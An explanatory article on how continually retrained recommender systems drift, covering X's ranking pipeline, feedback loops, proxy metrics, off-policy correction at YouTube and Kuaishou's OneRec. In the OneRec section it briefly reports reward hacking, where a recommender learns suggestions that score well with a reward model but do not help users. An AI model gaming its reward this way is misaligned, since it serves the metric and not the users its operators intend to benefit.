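# How platforms steer continually trained recommender systems toward long-term value

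## How a recommender trained on its own results can drift

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items (videos, posts, songs, products) each user of a platform sees. Social networks, video sites, music services and online shops have far more items than anyone could look through, so they rely on these systems. For large systems, the platform records what people click, watch, skip or buy, and trains models on those records to predict how the same people will respond to other items.

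Platforms keep training their recommender models after launch, a practice engineers call continual training. They update the models on fresh logs every few hours or days, and some do so every few minutes. The logs record how people responded to what the previous version of the model showed them. A system that learns this way can *drift*, moving away from what its users and operators want even though each update looks like an improvement.

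### One post's way to the screen

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its recommendation code, so researchers can trace a single post through a working system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) does this with the 2025 version of the code. The post it traces is a reply by a paying subscriber whom the viewer does not follow.

The reply first has to get past the *candidate generator*, the stage that picks hundreds of items out of millions. On X it gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from strangers. This stage has to be fast. Zou and Sun (2025), who reviewed 228 industrial papers with live tests in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems*, explain that platforms split the work into stages because a method that takes minutes to answer is useless to someone waiting for a page to load, even if it improves the recommendations. In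 the version X (2026) describes in the notes to its newer code, one network turns the viewer's history into a list of numbers and another does the same for every post. The generator then takes the strangers' posts whose numbers best match the viewer's. Filters drop posts the viewer has already seen and, in the 2025 code, anything older than 48 hours.

Next comes the *ranker*, a larger model that examines each surviving candidate more closely. For every post it estimates the probability of 15 different responses, among them a like, a reply and a repost. A *value model* then turns the estimates into one score by which the platform orders the posts:

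$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of response $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives that response. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 version gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In the weights X published in August 2026, a reply counts only 5.0.

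Changing one weight can reverse the order of two posts even if users' behaviour and the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 0.2% of a reply, while post B has 3%, 0.5% and 1%. Under the 2023 weights, A scores 0.097 and B scores 0.155, so B ranks first. If the reply weight were cut to 5.0 and the other two stayed the same, A would rank first, with 0.080 to B's 0.070.

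Li and Gao distinguish predicting the responses, which is a forecasting task, from setting the weights, which is a judgment by the platform. Continual training improves the forecasts but leaves the weights as people set them, so a system can get steadily better at predicting a response that was given too much weight. Some platforms replace the weighted sum with a neural network. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that even then, the platform writes rules that assign a value to each kind of past behaviour, and the network learns to predict that value. Platforms can also predict more than clicks and replies. Meta describes more than 100 prediction models behind Facebook's feed, including one for whether a person would call a post "worth your time" in a survey.

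At its default settings, the 2025 code then multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75 and that of a reply by another 0.75, so the reply in the audit keeps about 56% of its score. The system mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and other modules and shows the viewer the result. It logs what the viewer does, such as answering the reply, scrolling past it or closing the app, and the next training run uses that log.

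The next training run may be only minutes away. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which one group of machines trains on the stream of interactions and pushes new parameters to a central store. The machines that serve users fetch the parameters from there. In a production system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, training changed more than 10% of the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for particular users and items) within ten minutes. When the team held updates back, accuracy fell quickly, and it recovered as soon as an update arrived. *TAGR* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that runs a similar loop for livestream advertising on a service with over 400 million daily users.

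### What the logs leave out

Platforms have good reason to retrain so often. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) compared each day's interactions on an industrial platform with those of a fixed starting day and found that the gap kept widening throughout the measurement period. A recommender should follow real changes in taste, so a shift in the data is not by itself drift.

The trouble is that part of the shift comes from the recommender. *Inherit4Rec* (2026) splits the data at time $t$ into two factors:

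$$P_t(X, Y) = P_t(X)\,P_t(Y \mid X)$$

$X$ stands for the users, items and circumstances in the log, and $Y$ for the responses. When people's interests change, so does $P(Y \mid X)$, which describes how they respond to a given item. $P(X)$ changes when the population of users or the catalogue changes, but also when the platform changes its rules about what to show. A model trained on the combined stream cannot easily separate these causes.

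The review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that only recommended items receive feedback. For example, two new songs might each please one listener in ten. Each gets ten plays, and by luck the first collects two likes and the second none. A system that ranks by the observed rate then recommends the first. After a thousand more plays, that song's estimated like rate falls from 20% to about 10%, which is correct. The second song's estimate stays at zero because nobody hears it. The loop therefore corrects overestimates but leaves underestimates in place, however much data it collects this way.

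Real models are less crude than this. They also use information from similar items, so they usually have something on which to base predictions about a new song. But Zou and Sun report that new products with little history can stay underexposed for long periods in systems that rely heavily on past interactions.

### Three forms of drift

The unlucky song is a case of *exposure concentration*, in which the system shows some items more because it showed them before. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used the purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers to simulate two years of shopping, retraining the recommender every month on the simulated purchases. They varied how often customers picked from the recommended list and measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few account for nearly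 all sales. Under one of the eight recommenders they tested, the coefficient was 0.71 when customers ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. Under the same recommender, raising the share of recommended purchases from 20% to 80% increased sales of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and reduced sales of electrical outlets by 86%.

Most of the other recommenders also concentrated sales, though less sharply, and *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found the same general pattern in a simulated shop. The effect was mild with music-listening data. Barlacchi and colleagues also found that each person's consumption narrowed over time, but it is doubtful that the recommender caused this. The narrowing was similar regardless of how often the simulated customers accepted recommendations, and when they chose for themselves, 40%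 of their options came from what they already bought most.

Some songs are better than others, so concentration alone does not prove drift. A platform controls this form of drift if an item's exposure depends on how people respond when they are shown it, so that a good item can recover from a bad start.

*Proxy divergence* is drift in which the optimized metric rises but what it stands for does not. For example, people may click a headline that promises a cure for back pain, find an advertisement for a pillow and leave annoyed, yet the click counts as a success. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, compares this to selling apples only by their looks, which would leave shoppers with attractive apples that have little taste. Engagement (clicks, likes, comments, time watched) records an immediate reaction. It is a reasonably good measure of a joke's quality, which people can judge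 at once, but a poor measure of the quality of a factual claim.

Platforms have known of the problem for years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites this remark along with much similar evidence. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit that compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a newest-first feed. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse. A platform would have proxy divergence under control if, when the optimized metric went up, a separate measure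 of what it stands for, taken later or by asking people, also went up.

In *adaptation*, users and creators change their behaviour in response to the ranking. A cook who learns that watch time affects ranking may move the finished dish to the last ten seconds of the video. Moehring and colleagues mention creators who urge their followers to like a post because they believe likes raise its ranking, and shops that give sweepstakes entries for reshares. The next training run uses these likes and shares as if they showed real interest in the posts.

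Adaptation can also produce proxy divergence. In a small model by Cunningham, honest publishers choose their most clickable headline from the true ones, while dishonest publishers choose from all possible headlines, so the most clickable headlines are false more often than average. Readers become somewhat suspicious, but they keep clicking because an intriguing headline is sometimes true, and the pattern persists. Users also adapt when their tastes shift toward what the system suggests. Control here would mean that a signal keeps its meaning after people have had time to react to it, so that a like in the second year goes with about as much satisfaction as a like in the first.

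### Four senses of "maximize"

After a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, Cunningham and colleagues distinguished four meanings of the common claim that a platform maximizes engagement, watch time, or profit.

| Level | What it decides | Time scale | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What a team or the whole firm aims for | Ongoing | Daily active users, revenue, views of rule-breaking content |
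| Holdout goal | Whether a team's changes have paid off together | 6 to 12 months | Difference in daily users, views or quality from a group without the changes |
| Launch criterion | Whether one change goes live | 1 to 2 weeks | Difference in clicks, views or quality |
| Ranking weight | Which item goes above which | Each time a user opens the feed | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

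In a launch experiment, a platform tests a change on a random sample of users for a week or two and compares them with users who did not get it. If the chosen metrics improve, the platform usually releases the change to everyone.

A holdout group is a set of users from whom the platform withholds changes for months or years. Comparing them with other users shows the long-run effect of the changes, which has sometimes had the opposite sign from the early effect.

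Neither method catches adaptation by creators very well, because the same creators usually supply both groups of viewers.

The levels can easily conflict. According to Moehring and colleagues, TikTok's two key metrics are retention (whether and how often people come back) and time spent, yet its ranking relies on predictions of likes, comments and watching. Cunningham argues that the leaders of such companies care mainly about retention and would give up a lot of engagement for it. They set their teams short-term engagement targets largely because engagement is easier to measure. In principle, a platform could find the ranking weights that maximize retention. The workshop found no agreed way to do so, because experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and past data mix the effect of the weights with differences between users.

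### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Several methods against drift come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. In a feed, the *state* is the information available about a user at a given moment, such as recent viewing and the time of day. The *action* is the item, or list of items, that the system recommends. The *reward* is a number that measures how good the result was, and people decide what goes into it. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of recommending each item in a given state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ and state $s$.

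Every recommendation also changes the state from which the next one starts. A good video may leave someone curious about a new subject, and a bad evening may mean that the person does not open the app tomorrow. Reinforcement learning therefore adds up rewards over time:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Ranking by the next click amounts to setting $\gamma$ to zero. A higher value gives future clicks more weight, but the objective still includes only clicks.

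The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture of older policies, that produced the logged data a recommender learns from. When it differs from the policy being trained, engineers can reweight the log with importance weights to correct for what the older versions showed more or less often than the policy being trained would.

### What counts as long-term value

Nearly every platform says it wants long-term value. Meta, for example, writes that its predictions should make Facebook valuable to people in the long term and not only in the moment. In practice, the phrase has meant at least four things: hours of later viewing, return visits, the satisfaction people report when asked, and effects on society, such as less hostility between political camps. Moehring and colleagues define long-term user value by people's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations", which is closest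 to reported satisfaction but requires more than a good rating after one video.

These meanings often overlap. Misleading headlines annoy readers and also drive them away, so a platform that demotes such headlines can gain on several counts. But the meanings can also conflict, as when a person returns every night out of a habit they would like to break. Moehring and colleagues list retention among the clear signals of what users want, and compulsive use among the harms. Cunningham reports that demoting abuse, nudity or fiercely partisan politics often reduces retention, and that platforms do it anyway, partly from a sense of duty and partly because advertisers and regulators object to such material. Surveys do not settle the matter either, because platforms that asked users about this kind of content were often disappointed to find that users quite liked it.

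## Correcting for what earlier versions chose to show

A recommender's log contains many responses to the items that earlier versions showed often and few to the rest. Off-policy correction reweights the log to make up for this. Chen, Beutel and colleagues built it into a candidate generator at YouTube and published the method and its live results in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019). Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, considers this the cleanest public case of a formal reinforcement learning result being used in a mature production system.

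The generator was one of many that nominated videos for YouTube's home page and the panel beside a playing video. A separate ranker scored all the nominations. During the live tests, the team trained the generator continuously on events less than a day old.

### From logged choices to a policy

In the generator's policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the action $a$ is to nominate one video, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one event at a time, condenses the user's history into a list of numbers. The model compares this list with a similar list for each of several million videos and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

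Training follows REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. For each logged recommendation, it calculates $R_t$, the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. It then moves the parameters in the direction

$$R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The second factor is the change in the parameters that makes the logged choice more probable. The update therefore raises a video's probability a lot if it led to a lot of watching, and not at all if nobody clicked it. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, raising one lowers the others.

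REINFORCE assumes that the policy being trained also made the choices in the log. This was not true at YouTube, where the team collected data every few hours, updated the model many times before each release, and also used logs from other recommenders that worked quite differently. The behaviour policy, written $\beta$, was the mixture of all the policies that produced the log. A video that $\beta$ showed constantly appears in the log many times, and each time, training raises the probability of recommending it.

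The remedy is to multiply each push by an importance weight:

$$\omega(s,a) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

Suppose the older systems showed a video to one viewer in 100, and the new policy would show it to one in 20. Each logged showing then counts five times. If the older systems showed another video to one viewer in ten, and the new policy would show it to one in 50, each logged showing counts as a fifth of a showing. If $\beta$ is the older systems' probability of showing a video and $\pi$ is the new policy's, each showing has weight $\pi/\beta$. The old frequencies cancel on average, because $\beta \times \pi/\beta = \pi$, so the weighted log gives the same average result as a log the new policy had produced.

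### Ten items

Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated catalogue of ten items, in which item $i$ always earns a reward of $i$. The behaviour policy shows item $i$ with probability $(11-i)/55$, so the worst items appear most often. Item 1 gets 18% of the showings and item 10 gets less than 2%, which gives a mean reward of 4.0.

Without correction, the total push an item receives is its reward multiplied by its frequency in the log. Training settles where the probabilities are proportional to that product:

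$$\pi(i) = \frac{i\,(11-i)}{220}$$

Without correction, the mean reward rises only to 5.5. Items 5 and 6 get the highest probabilities, at 13.6% each, while item 10 gets 4.5%, the same as item 1, although its reward is ten times as high. With correction, training puts all the probability on item 10, and the mean reward is 10.

The paper's example covers one round of training, but a platform would keep training. The figures below extend the example and are not the paper's results. If the uncorrected policy collects the next log, a second round multiplies its probabilities by the rewards again. They become $i^2(11-i)/1210$, and the mean reward is about 6.6. Two further rounds raise it to 7.3 and then 7.8. The uncorrected loop moves toward the best item slowly, because each round starts from the exposure produced by the previous one. On a site where new videos arrive all the time, many would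 lose their audience's interest before the policy learned to show them often.

Neither method can learn about an item that is never shown. If the behaviour policy never shows item 10, uncorrected learning assigns it a probability of $10 \times 0 = 0$ in this round and all later ones. Correction doesn't help, because the weight multiplies entries in the log and the log has none for item 10. Training therefore settles on item 9, and would do so even if item 10 had a reward of 1,000. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024) gives the condition for avoiding this, known as common support, which is that the behaviour policy must give some probability to everything the new policy might recommend. A real model can guess at an unseen video from similar ones, but it does so by generalizing, and the weight doesn't help. Before YouTube tested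 the correction, it had already begun to pick some nominations at random, which supplied exploratory data.

### Making the weights usable

The formula requires $\beta(a \mid s)$, which YouTube had not recorded. The team did not control many of the systems that fed the log, and some were deterministic, so their recorded probabilities would have been 0 or 1 and of little use for weighting. The team instead estimated $\beta$ from the log by training a second output of the same network to predict which video the older systems would show to a user in a given state. If one system always picks video A in that state and another always picks video B, the estimate approximates how often each appears in the combined log.

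The main output learns only from videos that earned some reward, while the output for $\beta$ learns from every video in the log, because leaving out unrewarded videos would distort the estimate. Both outputs use the network's summary of the user, but the team blocked the $\beta$ output's training signal from altering that summary. Building a separate network for $\beta$ took more computing and didn't improve anything.

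A harder problem comes from sequences. The reward $R_t$ includes what people watched later in the day, and the older systems chose those later recommendations too. An exact correction has to account for them:

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s_t)}{d^{\beta}(s_t)} \times \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)} \times \prod_{t' > t} \frac{\pi(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}{\beta(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s)$ and $d^{\beta}(s)$ measure how often users end up in state $s$ under each policy. The long product makes the exact weight almost useless in practice, because a handful of sessions would determine what the model learns. A session with a ratio of 2 at each of ten steps gets a weight of 1,024, while one with a ratio of one half at each step gets a weight of about a thousandth.

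YouTube kept only the middle ratio, which is for the current recommendation. This one-step approximation makes the estimate much steadier but biased. As Rawat explains, it adjusts for which video was picked in a given state, but not for differences in how often users get into that state or for the later recommendations that helped to earn the reward. For example, if someone watches a short lesson on a chess opening and the old system follows it with a two-hour tournament, the lesson gets credit for the two hours, even if the new policy would have followed it with something else. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that the resulting loss has an upper limit, which grows with the difference between the two policies. The approximation is therefore safest when the new policy stays close to the old one, but correction also matters least in that case.

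Even a single ratio can get out of hand. Imagine that the older systems showed a video to one viewer in 100,000, and that this viewer left it playing all night. If the new policy's probability for the video climbs to 1%, the weight is 1,000, and one accident looks like a thousand enthusiastic viewers. The team therefore capped the weight:

$$\bar\omega(s,a) = \min\!\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)},\; c\right)$$

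With weights capped at $c = e^3$, or about 20, a chance event counts at most 20 times. But the cap applies to the videos that the older systems most underrepresented. If the new policy would show a good video 1,000 times as often as they did, its weight should be 1,000 but is limited to 20. The team also tried rescaling the weights within each batch and penalizing the new policy for moving away from the old one, but neither improved the results further.

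### Filling a page

YouTube shows people a page of videos, but the method described so far is designed to find the single best one. Learning about whole pages directly is infeasible because a catalogue of millions of videos yields too many possible sets. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that a user responds to at most one video in a set and that a video's expected reward does not depend on the others in the set.

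They also treated the set as $K$ independent draws from the policy, with duplicates removed. A video's chance of appearing at least once is then

$$\alpha(a \mid s) = 1 - \bigl(1 - \pi(a \mid s)\bigr)^K$$

What matters for a page is this probability of inclusion. Training for it multiplies every corrected update by the rate at which $\alpha$ grows with $\pi$:

$$\lambda_K(s,a) = K\bigl(1 - \pi(a \mid s)\bigr)^{K-1}$$

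With $K = 16$, the value YouTube used, a video with a probability of 0.1% has a multiplier of 15.8, so the probability of a good but unlikely video rises quickly. At 4.2%, the video has an even chance of inclusion and the multiplier is about 8. At 17%, the chance of inclusion is 95% and the multiplier is about 1. By 50%, the multiplier is close to zero. Training therefore stops raising a video's probability once it is nearly certain to appear, which leaves probability for other videos. With $K = 1$, the multiplier is always 1, so the correction is the ordinary one.

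In a second simulation, the task is to recommend two of ten items. One item has a reward of 10, another 9, and the remaining eight 1 each. The ordinary correction puts nearly all the probability on the best item, so the second-best is hardly more likely to be recommended than the poor ones. With the multiplier for $K = 2$, the policy splits most of its probability between the two good items, roughly 60 to 40 by Rawat's reading of the published chart.

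The assumptions make the calculation possible, but they are clearly false in some cases. Two videos about the same recipe compete for the same viewer, the first part of a series makes the second more attractive, and people often watch several recommendations from one page. Only live tests could show whether the resulting errors mattered.

### The live tests

YouTube ran each test on a small part of its traffic for several days, with the same reward in both groups.

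| Change | Compared with | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correction | No correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | Ordinary correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| K = 1 | K = 16 | −0.66% | Not reported |
| K = 2 | K = 16 | −0.35% | Not reported |
| K = 8 | K = 16 | +0.15% | Not reported |
| Weight cap of about 148 | Cap of about 20 | −0.52% | Not reported |

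The effects do not add up to a total, because each successful change altered the system against which the team tested the next.

The best evidence about drift, which is not in this table, is that the ordinary correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the uncorrected model's top ranks. Both models learned from the same data, almost all of which came from the uncorrected system because the test group was small. The corrected model still moved away from the videos that dominated that data, as the theory predicts. This is strong evidence that correction reduces exposure concentration in a working system.

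However, this measures only nominations. The ranker still determined which of these videos anyone saw, and Chen and colleagues do not report how the final exposure changed. As Rawat points out, they also give no measure of diversity or coverage for the top-K version, the one that increased viewing time.

The other results are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues took the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. But total viewing time stayed level, so people spent about half a percent less time on each video, which could also mean that they gave up on more of them. With top-K correction, people watched slightly fewer videos and spent about 1% more time on each. If the number of videos measured enjoyment, that would mean users enjoyed themselves less, yet top-K correction improved the team's main metric more.

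The paper's stated aim is long-term satisfaction, but the reward covered only 4 to 10 hours. A video could earn credit for an evening's viewing, and the score would not have dropped if the user felt the evening was wasted and stayed away for a week. Rawat adds that no experiment isolated the benefit of looking ahead. The team did not compare different discount factors, and in both simulations a recommendation had no effect on the user later.

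### Judging a policy before launch

The same weights can estimate how well a new policy would do before anyone uses it. This is off-policy evaluation, and its basic form is inverse propensity scoring:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(a_j \mid s_j)}{\beta(a_j \mid s_j)}\, r_j$$

The method is right on average, but an estimate from a single log can be badly wrong. In the ten-item catalogue, suppose a platform wants to know the value of always showing item 10 and has a log of 550 recommendations. About ten of them will be of item 10. Each of those gets a weight of 55, and the rest get zero. If the log contains exactly ten recommendations of item 10, the estimate is 10, which is correct. If it happens to contain 13, the estimate is 13, although no item has a reward above 10.

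Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$ fixes this example, because every entry with a nonzero weight has a reward of 10. This self-normalized estimate has a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows. The *direct method* instead trains a model of how users respond and uses it to predict the value of the new policy. Its estimates are steady, but the model's errors carry over into them. Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches by starting from the model's predictions and using weighted log entries to correct its errors. Gupta and colleagues note that the result is unbiased if either the response model or the record of the old probabilities is accurate.

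The choice of estimator matters. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) evaluated several music recommenders on the same log, in which the average session had a value of 0.59. With weighting alone, estimates for the new policies ranged from 1.31 to 1.47, more than twice the logged average. Doubly robust estimates ranged from 0.60 to 0.63, which is far more believable.

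Platforms often need only the difference in value between a new policy and the current one. *Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) shows that this difference can be easier to estimate than either value alone. When two policies are similar, the same lucky or unlucky log entries affect both estimates, so most of the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Rawat describes how Facebook used off-policy evaluation to filter new policies for Horizon, its system for deciding whether to send a notification. Six estimators predicted a new policy's value from existing logs, and the results determined which policies went on to a live test. The estimate is less direct for candidate generators, because their nominations pass through a ranker before reaching the user. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, a paper from Amazon, warns that the usual offline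 tests ignore this later stage, and that testing new models on interactions collected under earlier ones can create a feedback loop. A generator that finds good but neglected videos scores poorly if the test rewards it only for nominating videos that people already watched.

### Critics and longer corrections

One way to correct the one-step approximation is to estimate future rewards instead of taking them from the log. In an *actor-critic* method, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a second model that estimates the total reward to expect after a given recommendation. In the chess example, the critic could estimate the reward from what the viewer would go on to watch under the new policy, so the lesson would no longer get credit for the tournament the old system recommended. Chen and five co-authors presented an off-policy version for recommenders in 2022.

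*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2021) calls the stability of actor-critic algorithms unsatisfactory, because the policy learns from the critic's estimates while the critic is still learning. With a fixed log, the critic can also assign high values to items it has no data on, and the policy will then favour them. *A General Offline Reinforcement Learning Framework for Interactive Recommendation* (2023) proposes five ways to reduce this problem, all of which limit how far the new policy can move from the logged one. That makes training safer, but it also keeps the policy close to the exposure pattern that correction is supposed to undo.

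Much of the evidence for recommendation comes from simulations. *Exploration and Regularization of the Latent Action Space in Recommendation* (2023), for example, tested its actor-critic method in simulators built from public data. Rawat describes an offline actor-critic method that reached production at Meta, but it sets bids in advertising auctions, which is a much easier problem than choosing among millions of videos. Each action is a single number, and the learned controller has a couple of dozen parameters.

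Matveev and colleagues returned to the product of ratios and kept more of its terms. Their model processes a whole listening session in one pass, so calculating the ratio at every step takes little compute. Each weight includes the ratios for the current recommendation and up to nine later ones. They trained the model on a public set of five billion interactions from a music service. A like earned a reward of 1, and listening to a whole track earned another 0.1.

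The doubly robust estimate of a session's value was 0.613 without correction, 0.625 with one ratio, 0.629 with five and 0.631 with ten, then fell slightly with 15. The first ratio accounted for about two thirds of the gain, which supports YouTube's decision to use only one. The published comparison gives no margins of error for the small differences beyond the first ratio. All these results come from off-policy evaluation, and Matveev and colleagues name the lack of a live test as their main limitation.

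They also found that a cap of 0.5 worked best, far below YouTube's 20. Training starts from a copy of the estimated behaviour policy, so every ratio starts at 1 and every weight starts at the cap and can only fall. The method therefore reduces the influence of choices that the new policy has become less likely to make, but it never gives extra weight to tracks that the earlier policy rarely chose. A cap this low may help keep training stable, but it probably reduces exposure concentration much less than YouTube's version did.

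### Fresh recommendations and reward models

Some of the newest systems reduce the mismatch by learning from recommendations the current model has just generated. The best-known is Kuaishou's OneRec, which replaces the candidate generator and the ranker with a single model that produces a short code identifying a video. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) gives results from two apps. The model alone matched the company's existing multi-stage system almost exactly. When a reward model also selected among its suggestions, time spent rose by 0.54% in one app and 1.24% in the other.

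A reward model predicts how good a recommendation would be, so the recommender can be trained without showing that recommendation to anyone. *OneMall* (2026) describes this procedure for Kuaishou's shopping service. A recent copy of the recommender proposes several products for a customer. The platform's ranking model predicts how the customer would respond to each one, and a formula combines those predictions into one score per product. Training then makes the recommender more likely to recommend the products that scored above the group's average and less likely to recommend the others. Such methods still use an importance weight, but it compares the recommender with a recent copy of itself.

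Matveev and colleagues remark that systems like OneRec learn to agree with the reward model, which is in effect the ranker, rather than optimize long-term reward. The objection is fair because a ranker learns from logged responses, so any bias in its predictions passes to the new model, and generating fresh suggestions does not remove it. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which has Kuaishou co-authors, also takes its rewards from a frozen teacher model. It focuses on stability, since limits on the weights can leave some examples with no influence and a few bad recommendations can dominate the training.

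Kuaishou has since partly returned to learning from real user responses. According to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), the earlier reward model was vulnerable to *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to make suggestions that score well but are no better for users. The procedure also needed so much computing power that it was limited to 1% of users. The new version can instead learn from watch time, by comparing how long someone watched a video with how long that person usually watches videos of similar length. The top quarter of each batch by this measure counts as good, videos the user explicitly disliked count as bad, and the rest are not used in training.

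The log is a problem here too. According to the report, the original probabilities are unknown for videos that the older multi-stage system recommended, so the team sets the ratio to 1, which leaves those examples uncorrected. For the new model's own recommendations, the formula for a well-received video has the denominator $\max(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi)$, so its weight can't exceed 1 either. As with the cap of 0.5, a well-received video that the earlier version rarely showed gets no extra weight.

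New data helped Kuaishou. When OneRec was handling 25% of the traffic, the team compared training on the old system's logs alone with training on a mix of those logs and OneRec's own, using about the same number of examples. On the main app, the model trained only on old logs got 0.9% fewer video views than the first OneRec, while the model trained on the mix got 0.7% more. Time in the app rose by 0.17% and 0.23%, respectively. Similarly, Facebook's live comparison of its new notification policy was neutral at first and improved as the policy retrained daily on its own results. Continual training can therefore reduce the mismatch that correction addresses if the new policy gets enough traffic, but it cannot supply responses to items that the policy doesn't show.

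### The reward stays as it was

Importance weights change how much a logged response counts, but not what it measures. If the reward is a poor proxy for value, the better learning method can therefore do more harm. Suppose the rewards in the ten-item example are clicks, which match real value for every item except item 10, a misleading headline worth nothing to its readers. The uncorrected policy, which rarely shows item 10, gives readers a mean value of 5.0, while the corrected policy shows only item 10 and gives them zero.

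The YouTube tests provide no evidence on this form of drift. They measured viewing time and videos viewed, both engagement metrics, and the paper reports no survey results or return visits. Safety guarantees from this branch of research have the same gap. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, calls a new ranking policy safe if it performs at least as well as the current one. That protects a platform from launching a model that lowers the reward, but it doesn't help if the reward itself is wrong.

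In a live comparison on Kuaishou's main app, the choice of reward had a large effect on comments but little effect on time in the app. Training with the reward model raised comments by 15.5%, compared with 0.9% for training with playing time. Time in the app rose by 0.27% and 0.30%, respectively. These figures don't measure whether people were glad of the extra comments.

Jeunen and Ustimenko come closer to testing proxy divergence. They used off-policy methods to train policies to raise a learned reward on a large short-video platform, and ran two 14-day live tests on 6.4 million and 14.8 million users. The learned reward rose by between 0.04% and 0.27% in one test and between 0.14% and 0.32% in the other. Retention did not detectably change, and the margins of error rule out a gain of more than 0.07%. The increases in reward were small and two weeks is a short time for habits to shift,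 so these results do not prove that the learned reward failed as a proxy.

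## Exploration: showing items the system is unsure about

Reweighting a log adds no information about a video that the system never showed. To learn about such a video, a platform has to show it to people before it has good reason to expect that they will like it. Engineers call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means showing the items with the highest estimated value.

A system that only shows the items it rates highest never corrects an estimate that is too low, because it doesn't show that item again. Jeon, Lyu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Epinet for Content Cold Start* that many production recommenders keep a single estimate of each video's value, with no record of how much evidence supports it. A new video's estimate can easily be too low. On Facebook Reels, Meta's short-video service, only about 1% of recommendations earn a like. A video with exactly that rate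 has a 37% chance of getting no likes from its first 100 viewers.

The simplest remedy is *ε-greedy* exploration, which replaces a small share ε of recommendations with items picked uniformly at random. In a catalogue of millions, nearly every random pick is a poor match for the viewer. Chen and colleagues ruled it out for YouTube because it would probably produce inappropriate recommendations.

Random exploration is also wasteful. Researchers measure the waste by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always making the best choice. With a fixed share of random picks, regret grows in proportion to the number of recommendations, because the system keeps making bad picks long after it has evidence that they are bad. Methods that track uncertainty can slow this growth to the square root of that number, so 100 times as many recommendations cause only about ten times the regret. As Jeon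 and colleagues note, these guarantees come from an idealized problem much simpler than a real recommender.

### Random picks from a shortlist

YouTube chose *Boltzmann exploration* for the candidate generator that later received off-policy correction. It samples videos with the probabilities that the generator already calculates from its lists of numbers for the user, $s$, and for each video, $v_a$:

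$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(s^\top v_a / T)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(s^\top v_{a'} / T)}$$

The temperature $T$ sets the amount of randomness. At $T = 1$, three videos with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the temperature raises the first video's probability to 87%, and doubling it lowers that probability to 51%.

Calculating this probability for millions of videos on every visit would take too long, so a fast search first finds the $M$ videos with the highest scores, where $M$ is much larger than the $K$ places to fill. The generator takes the $K'$ most probable videos and samples the other $K - K'$ from the rest of the shortlist. This limits the risk of a terrible recommendation, but a video outside the top $M$ has no chance of being shown. The probabilities also don't account for the amount of evidence behind each score, so a video with ten showings and one with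 ten million are equally likely to appear if their scores match.

In a first live test at $T = 1$, sampling did not significantly change viewing time, which suggested that it did little harm. The test could not show any benefit from the resulting data because the team had not changed the training.

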